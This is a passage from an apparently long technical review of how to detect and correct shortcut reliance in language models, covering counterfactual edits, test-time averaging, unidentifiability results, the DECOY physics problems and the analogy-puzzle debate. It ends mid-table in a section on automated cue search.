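Matton and colleagues suggest using the language model's own sense of which texts are likely. A language model assigns a probability to any passage, and they set each version's weight in proportion to that probability. If most biographies of paralegals in the training data were about women, the model should find the "she" version of a paralegal's biography likelier. This recovers the optimal weights under two assumptions:

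- The probability that the model gives to a text equals the text's probability in the training data.
- The edited versions differ in probability only because of the shortcut, and not because one is longer or clumsier.

Neither is likely to hold exactly, so Matton and colleagues add three checks that need only unlabelled texts. First, they measure how far switching the shortcut moves the log-odds on average. If the shift is below 0.5, they use equal weights, since better ones would hardly matter. They also use equal weights if more than 80% of a typical text's weight falls on one version, which can happen when the editor writes one version more fluently. The last check is whether the two uses of the model agree. If "she" raises the score for "paralegal", the model should also give "she" a higher probability in texts whose content sounds like a paralegal's. The check fails if the rank correlation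 between the two is below 0.5. Matton and colleagues fixed these thresholds in advance, but concede that weights can pass the checks and still be wrong, because wrong weights don't always collapse onto one version.

The formula also implies that switching the cue shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every text. The checks use only the average shift, but a wide spread around it would suggest that the model of the data is wrong.

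### Two tasks and six models

In one test, Matton and colleagues asked models to grade 2,600 solutions to math problems, each followed by a sentence in which the user calls the solution correct, calls it incorrect or is unsure. In the other, the models classified the subjects of 582 biographies as attorneys or paralegals, with gender as the shortcut. The six models had between 1.5 and 12 billion parameters and came from the Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families.

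The researchers trained the models on data with a strong shortcut and then reversed the shortcut in the test data. For instance, 95% of the attorneys in the training data were men and 95% of the paralegals were women. Some models learned to predict every word of the input as well as the answer, some only the answer, and some had no extra training. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the six models. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. "Selected" means the three checks chose the weights.

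| Training | Task | No edits | Equal weights | Likelihood weights | Selected | Trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every word | Math | 0.062 | 0.700 | 0.745 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Every word | Occupation | 0.271 | 0.913 | 0.930 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Answer only | Math | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.654 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| Answer only | Occupation | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.814 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| None | Math | 0.113 | 0.609 | 0.621 | 0.609 | – |
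| None | Occupation | 0.762 | 0.792 | 0.793 | 0.792 | – |

An AUROC of 0.062 means the models ranked almost every pair in the wrong order, because they followed a cue that now pointed the other way. CTTA corrects most of these errors. The likelihood weights did well when the models had learned to predict the texts themselves, but badly on occupation when the models had learned only the answers. The assumption about text probabilities should fail in that case. The checks selected equal weights in every answer-only case, even though they used no information about how each model was trained.

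The untrained models scored only 0.113 on math, even though nobody had planted a shortcut in them. The same models scored 0.948 when the users' opinions were mostly right.

A good ranking did not always produce accurate decisions. With equal weights, the models trained on every word of the math data had an AUROC of 0.700 but classified only 52% of the solutions correctly at the usual cutoff of 0.5. Removing the shortcut also lowers performance if the association persists. On math texts where the opinions went with the answers as in training, the unedited models scored 0.961 and the selected method scored 0.725.

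These are favorable conditions for the theory. The researchers changed only the association between shortcut and label, as the theory assumes, and each edit in the math task swaps one sentence for another. Real deployments change in more ways, and most shortcuts are harder to edit cleanly.

The method also cannot show that the cue is a shortcut. At both mail services, deleting "urgent" shifts the spam score by 3.47 log-odds, far above the 0.5 that the strength check requires. This shows that the filter depends on the word, but not whether it should. If the money service averages over versions with and without "urgent", its filter falls back on requests for money and is right 75% of the time, even after spammers change their vocabulary. If the urgency service does the same, its filter's accuracy falls from 85% to 75%, and it discards what the staff look for. Likewise, in the math task, a user's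 opinion is a shortcut if it is a guess, but decent evidence if the user is a teacher who has checked the solution.

### Looking for what stays stable

Perhaps the data could show which cue to trust if the shortcut's link to the label varies from place to place and the intended cue's link does not. In Lin and colleagues' example, each service pools two mailboxes. At the money service, "urgent" matches the label 80% of the time in one mailbox and 90% in the other, while a request for money matches it 75% of the time in both. At the urgency service, "urgent" matches the label 85% of the time in both mailboxes, while a request for money matches it 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. Anyone who knows which mailbox each message came from can see which cue is stable, but the two services look the same once the mailboxes are mixed.

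Lin and colleagues prove that for any pooled data of this kind, there is another process that generates the same texts and labels but has different stable features. So no algorithm can always find the stable features from texts and answer labels alone, though one may succeed if its bias happens to favour those features.

They showed this with colored pictures of handwritten digits. The label had a stable link to the digit's shape in one dataset and to its color in the other. EIIL, a method that uses a biased first model to guess the environments (here, the equivalent of mailboxes), scored 67.2% on new data when shape was the stable feature and 17.8% when color was. Ordinary training scored 14.5% and 80.1%. Invariant risk minimization, which was given the true environments, scored 66.4% and 84.7%. A researcher who had tried only the shape dataset would have concluded that EIIL doesn't need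 environment labels.

Side information can sometimes replace the environment labels. Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, splits the data using information recorded with each example, such as its date or location. It works if the side information adds nothing about the label once the stable features are known, and if every shortcut's link to the label varies across some split based on that information. For spam, the date might work if spammers' vocabulary changes over the years while the definition of spam stays the same. In one test, the task was to detect smiles in photographs, and gender was the shortcut. Ordinary training and ZIN with one extra annotation per picture both got 47.6% accuracy in the worst test setting. ZIN got 67.3% with seven annotations per picture, and invariant risk minimization got 75.0% with the gender annotations themselves.

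Both conditions refer to features that nobody has identified yet, so the user has to argue for them from knowledge of the task. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) similarly argues that such requirements can't be verified without further assumptions, and proposes instead to assume something about the relative strength of the stable and the spurious correlation. That assumption may be no easier to defend. "Urgent" is the stronger cue in every mailbox at both services, so the user would also have to know whether the stronger cue is the shortcut.

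Even true environment labels may not be enough to identify the stable features. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove for a simple linear model that no amount of data will identify them if the shortcut's link to the label is equally strong in every environment. On synthetic data, an algorithm found more of the stable features when the environments differed more, rising from 20% to 100% as the paper's measure of this difference rose from 0.1 to 0.6. The paper also constructs cases where the data are enough to identify the stable features but no fast algorithm can find them, provided a certain search problem is as hard as assumed. These are worst cases and may not describe ordinary text, but they show that a search can fail even when the data contain the answer.

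### What new unlabelled text adds

Unlabelled text from the place where a model will be used can reveal more if the training data had labels for the shortcut cue as well as the answer. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, train a model to predict the answer and the cue together. They assume that texts with a given answer and cue have the same distribution everywhere, and that only how common each combination is changes. They then find the proportions of the combinations that make the new texts most probable. These proportions are unique if the texts contain enough information to tell the combinations apart.

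In the 80-and-20 example, if the association reversed in the new data, this method would change the cue's λ from 1.39 to −1.39, and the cue would count against a positive label. In tests on colored digits and chest X-rays, when the new association was strong in either direction, the adapted models beat models that ignored the cue. The method's aim differs from Matton and colleagues' because it uses the cue and leaves open whether a model should.

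A more modest goal is to learn how often a model is right on the new texts. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that this is no easier in general. Even with perfect knowledge of the old labelled data and the new texts, we can identify an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if our assumptions also fix the probability of each label for each new text, and those probabilities would be enough to write down the best possible classifier.

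Two common assumptions meet this requirement, and they can lead to different answers. Suppose that half of the old emails are spam, and "urgent" appears in 90% of the spam and 40% of the rest. A filter that flags every email containing the word is right for 75% of the old emails. In the new mail, "urgent" appears in 80% of messages instead of 65%.

- *Covariate shift* means that the same text is as likely to be spam as before, and the new texts are of kinds that the old data covered. Of the old emails with "urgent", 69% were spam, and of those without it 86% were not. The filter's new accuracy is 0.8 × 0.69 + 0.2 × 0.86, or about 73%.
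- *Label shift* means that spam and ordinary mail each look the same as before, but their proportions have changed. For "urgent" to appear in 80% of messages, 80% of them must now be spam. The accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 84%.

Nothing in the new texts favors one answer. If spammers have changed their habits, both can be wrong.

Garg and colleagues nevertheless offer a method that often works for estimating a model's error on unlabelled text. They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of old labelled examples below it equals the model's error rate on those examples. The share of new texts below the same threshold is the estimated error. The estimate was off by 1.6 percentage points on average for product reviews and by about 7 for toxic comments. They prove that the method stays accurate in a toy case where only the strength of a shortcut changes, but it overestimates accuracy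 if the range of the legitimate feature also shrinks.

Another popular method that needs no labels is to compare several models, but models that share a shortcut will agree on the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) point out in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* that the usual methods for estimating accuracy from agreement assume independent errors. They drop that assumption and instead use part of the intended rule, that exactly one of two opposite claims is true. If two models each agree that 61 is smaller than 72 and also agree that it is larger, they share an error, and researchers can detect it without knowing which claim is true.

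Counting such cases gives a guaranteed minimum for the rate at which both models accept a false claim. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no higher minimum can be guaranteed without labels. In their experiments with 15 open models, the count covered between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. In the remaining cases, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which looks the same as a correct judgement. A model that accepts any comparison containing the word "larger" and rejects the rest would make only errors of this kind.

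## Building counterfactual tests for ordinary language

Matton and colleagues could average over versions of a text because they assumed an editor that changes only the shortcut. Most ways of measuring reliance on a shortcut need such an editor in some form. In ordinary language, however, changing one property usually changes others, and nobody can look up the correct answer for a newly edited sentence.

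### Invariance tests, sensitivity tests and how people make them

A counterfactual test compares a model's outputs on a text and on an edited copy. In an invariance test, the edit should leave the correct answer unchanged, as when someone swaps in another director's name in "Spielberg's new film is brilliant". In a sensitivity test, the edit should change the correct answer, as when someone deletes "not" from "The differential will not grow".

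Invariance and sensitivity tests catch opposite faults. A classifier that calls every review positive would pass any invariance test, and one that reverses its answer after every edit would do well on sensitivity tests. An invariance test needs no answer labels, because its designer only has to know that the edit leaves the correct answer unchanged, whereas a sensitivity test requires knowing the new answer. Both tests usually start from a named cue, and both rely on the part of the intended rule that determines how the edit should affect the answer.

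Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had crowdworkers write sensitivity tests. The workers received a film review or an NLI example with a new label, and revised the text to fit that label while keeping it coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. Classifiers trained on the original texts did badly on the revised ones, and vice versa. A revised review keeps its genre and actors but has the opposite label, so if the genre or an actor was correlated with the original label, it now predicts the wrong label. This approach needs answer labels but no shortcut labels, because the workers don't have to know which cues a model uses.

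Crowdworkers have habits of their own, as SNLI showed. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), by Matt Gardner and many co-authors, therefore recommends that the people who built a dataset edit its test items themselves, making small changes that usually change the answer. An original item and its edited versions form a contrast set. Models scored lower on the contrast sets than on the original test items, by up to 25 points.

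Generating examples from templates is much faster than expert editing. A researcher works out the answer once for each template, and a computer fills in the nouns and verbs, as McCoy and colleagues did for HANS. The resulting sentences are uniform and often stilted.

Language models can edit ordinary prose very cheaply. For *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite each of 25,000 film reviews twice. But when a model edits a text, there is no guarantee of what the correct answer for the new version is.

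However someone makes the edit, it supports a conclusion about a single property only if four conditions hold:

1. The property really changes.
2. Someone knows the correct answer to the edited text.
3. Everything else that could affect the model stays the same.
4. The edited text is as natural and as hard as the original.

### Checking that the cue has gone and the answer has stayed

Some texts lack the property that a counterfactual rewrite is supposed to change. Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to change the sentiment of chatbot replies. One reply asked whether the user wanted clothes folded to the same size or perfectly square. That question has no sentiment to reverse, but after two rewrites it contained the phrases "annoyingly the same size" and "frustratingly square".

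*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests whether BERT and RoBERTa rely on cues proposed by an automated search. Each cue is written as a line of code, such as a check for "no", "never" or a similar word in the hypothesis. GPT-4o makes a small edit meant to remove the cue without changing the label. The code then checks that the cue is gone, and a second model, Qwen3-32B, judges whether the label still fits. If an edit fails, GPT-4o tries again with comments on what went wrong.

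Code was a good choice for the first check. When language models had to decide whether such patterns were present, Qwen3-32B agreed with the code 93.9% of the time, but only 84.8% of the time when a pattern combined two conditions or included a negation. On those harder patterns, the weakest model agreed with the code 58.2% of the time. However, the code checks only surface wording, so it can miss that a hypothesis without the word "never" is still negative because of a phrase like "failed to".

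It is harder to check whether the label is still correct after an edit. One graduate-level reviewer read 100 edits that Qwen3-32B had accepted, five for each of 20 cues. The cue was gone in 98 of them, and the original label was still correct in 94. Five of the six label failures were among the 50 NLI edits, and the other was among the 50 edits to online comments, which the classifiers label as toxic or harmless. The five NLI failures were borderline cases that the reviewer chose to count, such as an edit that changed "never" to "rarely", and a more lenient reviewer might have passed all 50. The share of NLI edits that kept their label was 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 96%.

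Ravuru and Srivastava also tested the judging model, Qwen3-32B, on 1,350 NLI items over which people disagree. Each item has labels from 100 people. The model accepted or rejected each of the three possible labels in turn, and its decisions agreed with the majority 80.3% of the time. Two of the three labels are always wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 66.7%. Qwen3-32B accepted about 16% of the wrong labels. However, the majority on such items can be a near tie, so some of the model's disagreements may not be mistakes. The audit is a better guide to ordinary edits, but these results still matter because softening "never" to "rarely" can easily turn a clear item into a contested one.

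### What a 6% label error does to a small effect

Ravuru and Srivastava say that a model exploits a cue if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than 0.03 on average and the drop is statistically significant. A model that ignores the cue and answers correctly can still meet this definition. Suppose 100 edits remove the cue, and six of them also change the correct answer, perhaps from "contradiction" to "neutral". The model's probability for "contradiction" stays the same on the other 94 and rightly falls on those six. If it falls by 0.8 on the six, the average drop is 0.06 × 0.8 = 0.048, so the test wrongly counts the model as exploiting the cue.

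In general, if e is the share of faulty edits,

measured drop = (1 − e) × drop on valid edits + e × drop on faulty edits

The table shows the average drop for a model that ignores the cue entirely.

| Share of faulty edits | Drop of 0.2 on each | Drop of 0.5 on each | Drop of 0.8 on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.016 |
| 6% | 0.012 | 0.030 | 0.048 |
| 10% | 0.020 | 0.050 | 0.080 |

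More edits of the same quality would not help, because the faulty ones all bias the result in the same direction. A larger sample only makes the biased estimate more precise, and a significance test will not detect the bias. In a sensitivity test, label errors also penalize a good model: if an edit was meant to change the correct answer but didn't, a model that rightly keeps its answer looks insensitive.

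Most of the effects Ravuru and Srivastava found for BERT are well above 0.03. Removing word overlap lowered the probability of "entailment" by 11 to 15 percentage points, depending on how they defined overlap. If 10% of the edits are faulty, label errors could account for at most 10 points, and only if every faulty edit moved the probability from 1 to 0. Label errors could in principle explain the 7.9-point drop for negation words, though borderline edits would seldom move a model as far as that would require.

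Running the same edits on RoBERTa provides a useful control. For three cues associated with contradiction, BERT's probability fell by 7 to 10 points and RoBERTa's by less than 3. If faulty edits had caused BERT's drop, they should have lowered the probability about as much for RoBERTa, the stronger model. This comparison takes almost no extra effort, but it works only if at least one of the models does not use the cue.

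### Keeping everything else the same

In most of their tests, Ravuru and Srivastava removed several cues at once when a text contained more than one. They acknowledge that an edit cannot hold every other property fixed, and they treat the measured drop as an upper limit on each cue's contribution. This limit holds only if the cues affect the prediction in the same direction, since opposing cues would partly cancel. For online comments, they also tried removing one cue while keeping the others. Interjections were associated with a 24-point drop for BERT when removed together with other cues, but their effect was no longer significant when they were removed alone (p = 0.068).

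Cues that a good reader needs, such as "not", are harder to test, because removing them should often change the answer. Joshi and colleagues point out that the tester has to keep the cue and change the context until the correct answer changes. But the new context introduces other features that the model also has to handle.

HANS has this problem. Joshi and colleagues compared HANS with ordinary MNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise. Both test sets use answer labels and a cue that a computer can count. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model got right.

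| Model | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed | MNLI, entailed | MNLI, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2 | 12.9 | 96.4 | 82.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9 | 56.2 | 97.1 | 93.6 |

If overlap misleads RoBERTa-large, the model should do much worse on pairs that are not entailed than on pairs that are. The gap is 43.7 points in HANS but only 3.5 points in MNLI. Joshi and colleagues explain that HANS also requires knowledge of constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive ("The senators were helped by the managers") and adverbs of probability ("Probably the artists saw the authors"). A model may fail on HANS because its training data contained few examples of these constructions.

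The MNLI figure has a weakness too. Negation could account for many of the MNLI training pairs that contradict the overlap rule, so RoBERTa-large may get such pairs right by using negation as a second shortcut. The hypotheses can also contain a few words missing from the premise, which may reveal the answer. HANS probably overstates the model's reliance on overlap, and the MNLI subset probably understates it. Testing the same rare constructions with little word overlap could help separate the explanations. If the model still failed, overlap would not be the main cause.

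### Rewriting the rewrite

Reber and colleagues found a way to cancel some side effects without having to list them. They study reward models, which score a chatbot's answers as a stand-in for human preferences. They want to know how much an attribute such as positive sentiment raises the score:

average effect = E[ R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0)) ]

Here R is the score, X is the prompt, and Y(1) and Y(0) are otherwise identical versions of the answer with and without the attribute. In practice, GPT-4o writes the missing version and makes other changes too. For example, it nearly always corrects typos, whatever the instruction.

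When a language model rewrites a text to change one feature, it can change others too. The RATE paper tests the effect of this on film reviews, with letters scrambled only in those that began with a vowel. A reward model's score should depend on typos but not on whether the first letter is a vowel. One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant ("Great to see some of my favorite stars") and fixed the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points. RATE has GPT-4o rewrite the text again to start with a vowel ("It was great to see") and compares the two rewrites. The second rewrite also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect is zero.

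The algebra is short. Suppose that a score is the sum of a part A that depends on the attribute and a part B that depends on side properties such as typos. Let B₀ be the side part for the original text and B₁ the side part for anything GPT-4o has rewritten. If the original has the attribute, then

original − rewrite = A(1) − A(0) + B₀ − B₁

second rewrite − first rewrite = A(1) + B₁ − A(0) − B₁ = A(1) − A(0)

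As the researchers added typos to more of the words, the estimates from single rewrites and from unedited reviews became more negative, while RATE's stayed near zero. For real reward models, comparing unedited long and short answers gave a much larger estimate of the effect of length than RATE did. RATE needs labels for the attribute but does not need answer labels or an intended rule, because it measures how much a model relies on the attribute, not whether that reliance is legitimate.

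The cancellation depends on two assumptions, one of which is that GPT-4o makes the same kinds of side changes in both directions. If it added headings whenever it lengthened an answer and removed them whenever it shortened one, the two rewrites would differ in headings as well as length, and RATE would attribute the effect of both to length. The typo test is a favorable case because GPT-4o corrects typos in both directions.

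The other assumption is that the attribute and the side properties affect the score separately. If a reward model penalized a gloomy tone only in sloppily written answers, RATE would miss the penalty, because both versions it compares are tidy.

RATE's result therefore applies to rewritten text, which may differ a good deal from what people write. In one dialogue, the original reply said it did not understand the question and asked what "task rabbit" meant. Asked to make this reply more positive, GPT-4o explained the service instead. It kept the explanation when it rewrote the reply again in a less positive tone. The original scored 0.077, the first rewrite 0.108 and the second 0.094. Comparing the two rewrites with each other, rather than the first rewrite with the original, reduces the apparent effect of sentiment from 0.031 to 0.014 because it leaves out some of the reward for answering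 the question. But the remaining 0.014 is the effect of sentiment on an explanation that the original reply did not contain.

A second rewrite also can't fix a first one that fails to make the intended change. Reber and colleagues write that rewrite quality has no ground truth, so someone has to read samples and judge them.

### Physics problems whose answer provably stays the same

In some domains, a proof can replace part of the reviewer's work. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) presents DECOY, a collection of 155 families of physics problems. Each family consists of four versions of one problem, which differ only in a detail that should not matter. In one family, the task is to find the kinetic energy of a 2.0 kg object moving at 6.0 m/s in a laboratory with a floor area of 10, 20, 40 or 80 m².

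Each family starts as a template with the governing law, the values and the detail to vary. A computer algebra program rearranges the law to give the answer and lists the symbols that remain. Here the expression is

E = ½mv², with the symbols m and v

The floor area is not on the list, so changing it cannot affect the answer, 36 J. The program also recalculates the answer and checks that the values are physically plausible. DECOY therefore has all three kinds of ground truth: the answer, the cue's position in each prompt, and the intended rule as an equation.

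In 35 families the detail is an irrelevant quantity like the floor area. In 105 it has the same units as the answer, such as the torque of a separate wrench in a question about torque. The other 15 restate a needed quantity in different units, for example 200 W as 0.2 kW. The proof in these families shows that the two expressions are equal.

Mishra and colleagues feed each model the correct answer y* and read off the probability that the model assigns to it. A family's sensitivity is the largest drop from the first version to any of the others:

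S = max over j of [ log p(y* | version 1) − log p(y* | version j) ]

S is measured in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. They call a family sensitive if S is at least 0.5 nats, meaning the probability fell by a factor of at least 1.65. They fixed this threshold on a pilot set before the main analysis. A perfect solver would score 0 on every family.

On the kinetic energy problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the correct answer of 36.0 J all four times. But the log probability of that answer fell by 1.03 nats between the first version and the last, which reduced its probability to about 36% of the initial value.

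Qwen was sensitive in 70 of the 140 families in the main comparison (50.0%), and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 32 (22.9%). Only 25 families were sensitive for both. Across the 100 families with matching units, the size of the drop in the right answer's log probability hardly correlated with how close the irrelevant number was to the answer (0.07), but some of the largest drops came when the two were close. In a problem whose answer was 18 N, a wall temperature of 18 °C lowered the log probability of the right answer by 2.30 nats.

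They then tried to predict which families would be sensitive before Qwen answered. A probe that used Qwen's internal activations reached an AUROC of 0.760. A classifier that used only the entropy of Qwen's next-word probabilities (how spread out they are) reached 0.727. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.074 to 0.141, so the probe may be no better than the much simpler classifier. A probe trained to predict whether Qwen would answer correctly did about as well, at 0.766, which suggests that much of what the probes detect is difficulty.

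In a final experiment, they switched off four attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, in one layer of Qwen. On 20 strongly sensitive families, the average effect was 1.87 on a scale where 1 means the drop has gone, so Qwen became more confident with the misleading number than it had been in the first version. One head accounted for nearly all of the effect. Random changes of the same size averaged 0.02, and accuracy on 40 other families stayed about the same. The heads clearly affect the drop, but removing only the cue's influence would have given an average of 1. The same procedure had no reliable effect in Llama or in a DeepSeek model.

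### Whether a fall in confidence is shortcut use

When the floor area changes Qwen's probabilities, Qwen's output depends on the floor area to some degree. This may not be a shortcut, since a shortcut has to predict the right answer in some data and floor areas do not predict kinetic energy. A broader rule might qualify, because the numbers in a textbook problem usually matter and a number in the right units may well be part of the answer. A model that had learned this pattern would be biased towards a wrench's 6.9 N·m when the answer is 6.928 N·m. The near-matches fit this explanation, but the weak overall correlation suggests that it is incomplete. Mishra and colleagues leave open whether the model used the irrelevant detail as a step in its reasoning.

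Some of the drops are also hard to describe as a loss of confidence. In the wrench problem, Qwen was wrong in all four versions. The probability of the correct answer was about 10⁻²⁰ in the first version and fell by 10 nats, to about 10⁻²⁴, in the version with the near-match. These values are probably so small partly because the scored answer has the unit as "N*m" and the models write "N.m". Llama answered 8 N·m every time, but the family counts as sensitive for Llama too, because the probability of an answer it would practically never give fell by 2 nats.

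Qwen's written answers are better evidence here. The model answered 13.86 N·m in the first version and 6.84 N·m when the wrench's torque was 6.9, so the irrelevant number clearly influenced it.

If the answer stays the same, how much a half-nat drop matters in practice depends on the starting probability. A fall from 0.9 to 0.55 matters to someone who samples several answers or sends uncertain cases to a human, while a fall from 0.001 to 0.0006 matters to almost no one.

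Another problem is that the versions in the equivalent-unit families are not equally hard. One family includes the question "Meter A reports the power as 200 W. What is that power in watts?" Answering it only requires copying the number, while the version with 0.2 kW requires a conversion. The correct answer is provably the same, but the algebra cannot show that one version is harder. All five of these families in the main comparison counted as sensitive, with an average drop of 9 nats, which reflects this difference in difficulty.

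### What ordinary language lacks

The proof works because the equation lists everything the answer depends on. Nobody can write such a list for whether a review is positive or whether one sentence entails another. Someone checking an edit may find no way it could have changed the answer, but that does not prove that none exists. Changing a number in a physics problem also leaves the grammar and length of the text almost unchanged, whereas replacing "never" in a sentence means choosing another word with its own meaning and associations.

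Among language tests, templates like those in HANS come closest to proving that the expected answer is correct, because grammar guarantees that answer for every pair of nouns that fits the template. But this works only for the few constructions whose logic someone has worked out in advance.

Even in physics, the proof applies only to the equation, so someone has to decide that the English prompt describes the same situation. This is why the wrench problem states that the second system is "mechanically isolated". Readers also tend to assume that a problem mentions only what matters, so they might wonder why it gives the floor area. Mishra and colleagues planned to have people check whether each detail reads as irrelevant, but had not yet done so.

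### The objection that edited tasks demand extra skills

A model can fail an edited task because the edit made it harder, even if it never used a shortcut on the original. Researchers have argued about this for years using letter puzzles. For example, if "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", most people say "i j k l" should become "i j k m". Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 matched or beat students on many such puzzles, and concluded that it could reason by analogy.

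Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, suspected that GPT-3 had seen similar letter puzzles in training, so they gave it a shuffled alphabet that begins "x y l k w b f z t n". In this alphabet, "b f z t" becomes "b f z n". The rule is still to replace the last letter with the one that follows it, but the familiar order no longer helps. GPT-3 did much worse than people on most types of puzzle, though Hodel and West used the human scores only to confirm that their problems were valid.

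Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a more systematic version with 263 people and three GPT models. They moved between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with other symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people's scores stayed fairly constant across alphabets, while the models' scores fell. Overall, people averaged 75% correct, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%.

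Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that a shuffled alphabet forces a model to convert letters into positions, which requires counting, a known weakness of language models. They tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code, which it used mainly to find each letter's position. This version did about as well as people, while GPT-4 without code did significantly worse.

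The comparison is weaker evidence for the claim than it seems. GPT-4 without code was told to give only the answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning too, so the improvement may come partly from working step by step.

Lewis and Mitchell answered that the puzzles require no counting, since a solver only needs to know which letter comes next in the list. In their earlier test, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time, and the previous letter 97% of the time when one of the two letters had moved. This is a good control, but it covers only one step. The solver must also notice the relation in one string and apply it to another, and a model may be able to do each step but not combine them.

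Lewis and Mitchell's second task avoids the question of counting. It shows a three-by-three grid of numbers with one missing, and the solver has to work out the pattern. When they moved the gap from the bottom right corner to a random place, people's accuracy rose from 72% to 77%, while GPT-4's fell from 81% to 48%. GPT-4 could identify where the gap was in all nine positions they tried. Replacing the digits with unfamiliar symbols made almost no difference, so novelty alone doesn't explain the fall. But moving the gap may still require something extra of a language model, because when the gap is at the end, the answer continues the text, which these models are trained to do.

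A human control can show when an edit has made a task harder for everyone, but an edit that leaves the task equally hard for people may still make it harder for a model. Lewis and Mitchell also rewrote the correct answers to 18 puzzles about stories to remove superficial similarities. GPT-4's score fell from 86% to 72%, but people's scores fell from 78% to 70%, so at most the 6-point difference between the drops counts against GPT-4. With only 18 stories, that difference could easily be due to chance.

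A stronger control would be a second edit that requires the same extra skill but leaves the suspected shortcut available. If accuracy falls by 30 points on the main edit and by 25 on the control, the shortcut explains at most a small part of the fall. Designing such a control requires guessing what the extra skill is, and Webb and colleagues disagreed with Lewis and Mitchell about what it was.

The shuffled alphabet is much less of an obstacle for newer models. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five models 1,200 of these puzzles each, half using neighboring letters and half using letters two places apart.

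| Model | Neighboring letters | Two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning effort) | 99.17% | 97.33% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% |

People scored 51.5% on the harder half in Webb and colleagues' experiment. GPT-5.4 scored 89.33% on the easier half at its low effort setting, about 10 points lower than at its high one. If the amount of reasoning changes the score this much, a low score on an edited puzzle is weak evidence that a model solves the ordinary version by a shortcut. This favors Webb and colleagues' side of the argument, though it doesn't show how GPT-3 solved the original puzzles. The high scores are also ambiguous, because the benchmark uses a single shuffled alphabet that has been public since 2023, and newer models may have seen it in training.

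## Searching for shortcuts nobody has named

Most of the tests described so far start from a cue that a researcher already suspects. When nobody suspects the right cue, someone has to search for it, and the results can support three different claims. In the earlier example, most of a company's urgent emails carry one branch office's signature. The signature has an *association* with urgency if emails that carry it are urgent more often than others, which anyone can check by counting the old decisions, without running a model. The company's model shows *reliance* on the signature if deleting it changes the model's output. That reliance is *illegitimate* if the signature should not matter, which depends on the policy that defines "urgent".

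Each of these claims needs its own evidence. A model may ignore a cue that predicts the label in its training data. It may also react to a detail that predicts nothing, as Qwen did to the floor area in Mishra and colleagues' physics problems. Most people would want a sentiment classifier to rely on the word "brilliant", which often appears in favourable reviews.

### How UNMASK searches

UNMASK, the method that Ravuru and Srivastava used on BERT and RoBERTa, automates the search for cues in a labelled dataset. On MultiNLI (MNLI), it has four steps:

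1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes up to five surface patterns per batch. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns "true" or "false" for any sentence pair. This produced 625 candidates, of which 172 were left after the removal of duplicates and faulty code.
2. A program runs the 172 tests on the examples and compares the results with the answer labels. A cue survives if it has a significant association with some label in 70% of the examples and again in the other 30%. The ten cues with the best mix of strength and frequency go on to the next step.
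3. A screen looks at examples where the cue and the label disagree. For instance, some pairs have a negation word but are not contradictions. If BERT answers "contradiction" on these significantly more often than on pairs without a negation word, the cue stays in.
4. GPT-4o makes the label-preserving edits described earlier. The cue counts as confirmed if they lower the probability of the associated label significantly and by more than 0.03 on average.

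A full run cost about $10 in model fees.

Only UNMASK's proposal step works from unlabelled examples, although Ravuru and Srivastava describe the input that way. The statistical filter and the screen both use answer labels, and the editor needs the label it must preserve. UNMASK doesn't need shortcut labels, because the code can mark every example that contains a cue.

It also relies on GPT-4o for part of the intended rule. The prompt defines the task and asks for patterns that are not essential to getting it right, so GPT-4o judges which patterns are legitimate before any are counted. The only later check on legitimacy is a crude filter that discards any cue appearing in more than 90% of a label's examples, on the assumption that the cue is part of what the label means.

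### Results on MNLI

The edits confirmed nine of the ten cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows six of the ten cues. The odds ratio is the odds of the label among examples with the cue, divided by the odds among examples without it.

| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Drop for BERT (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
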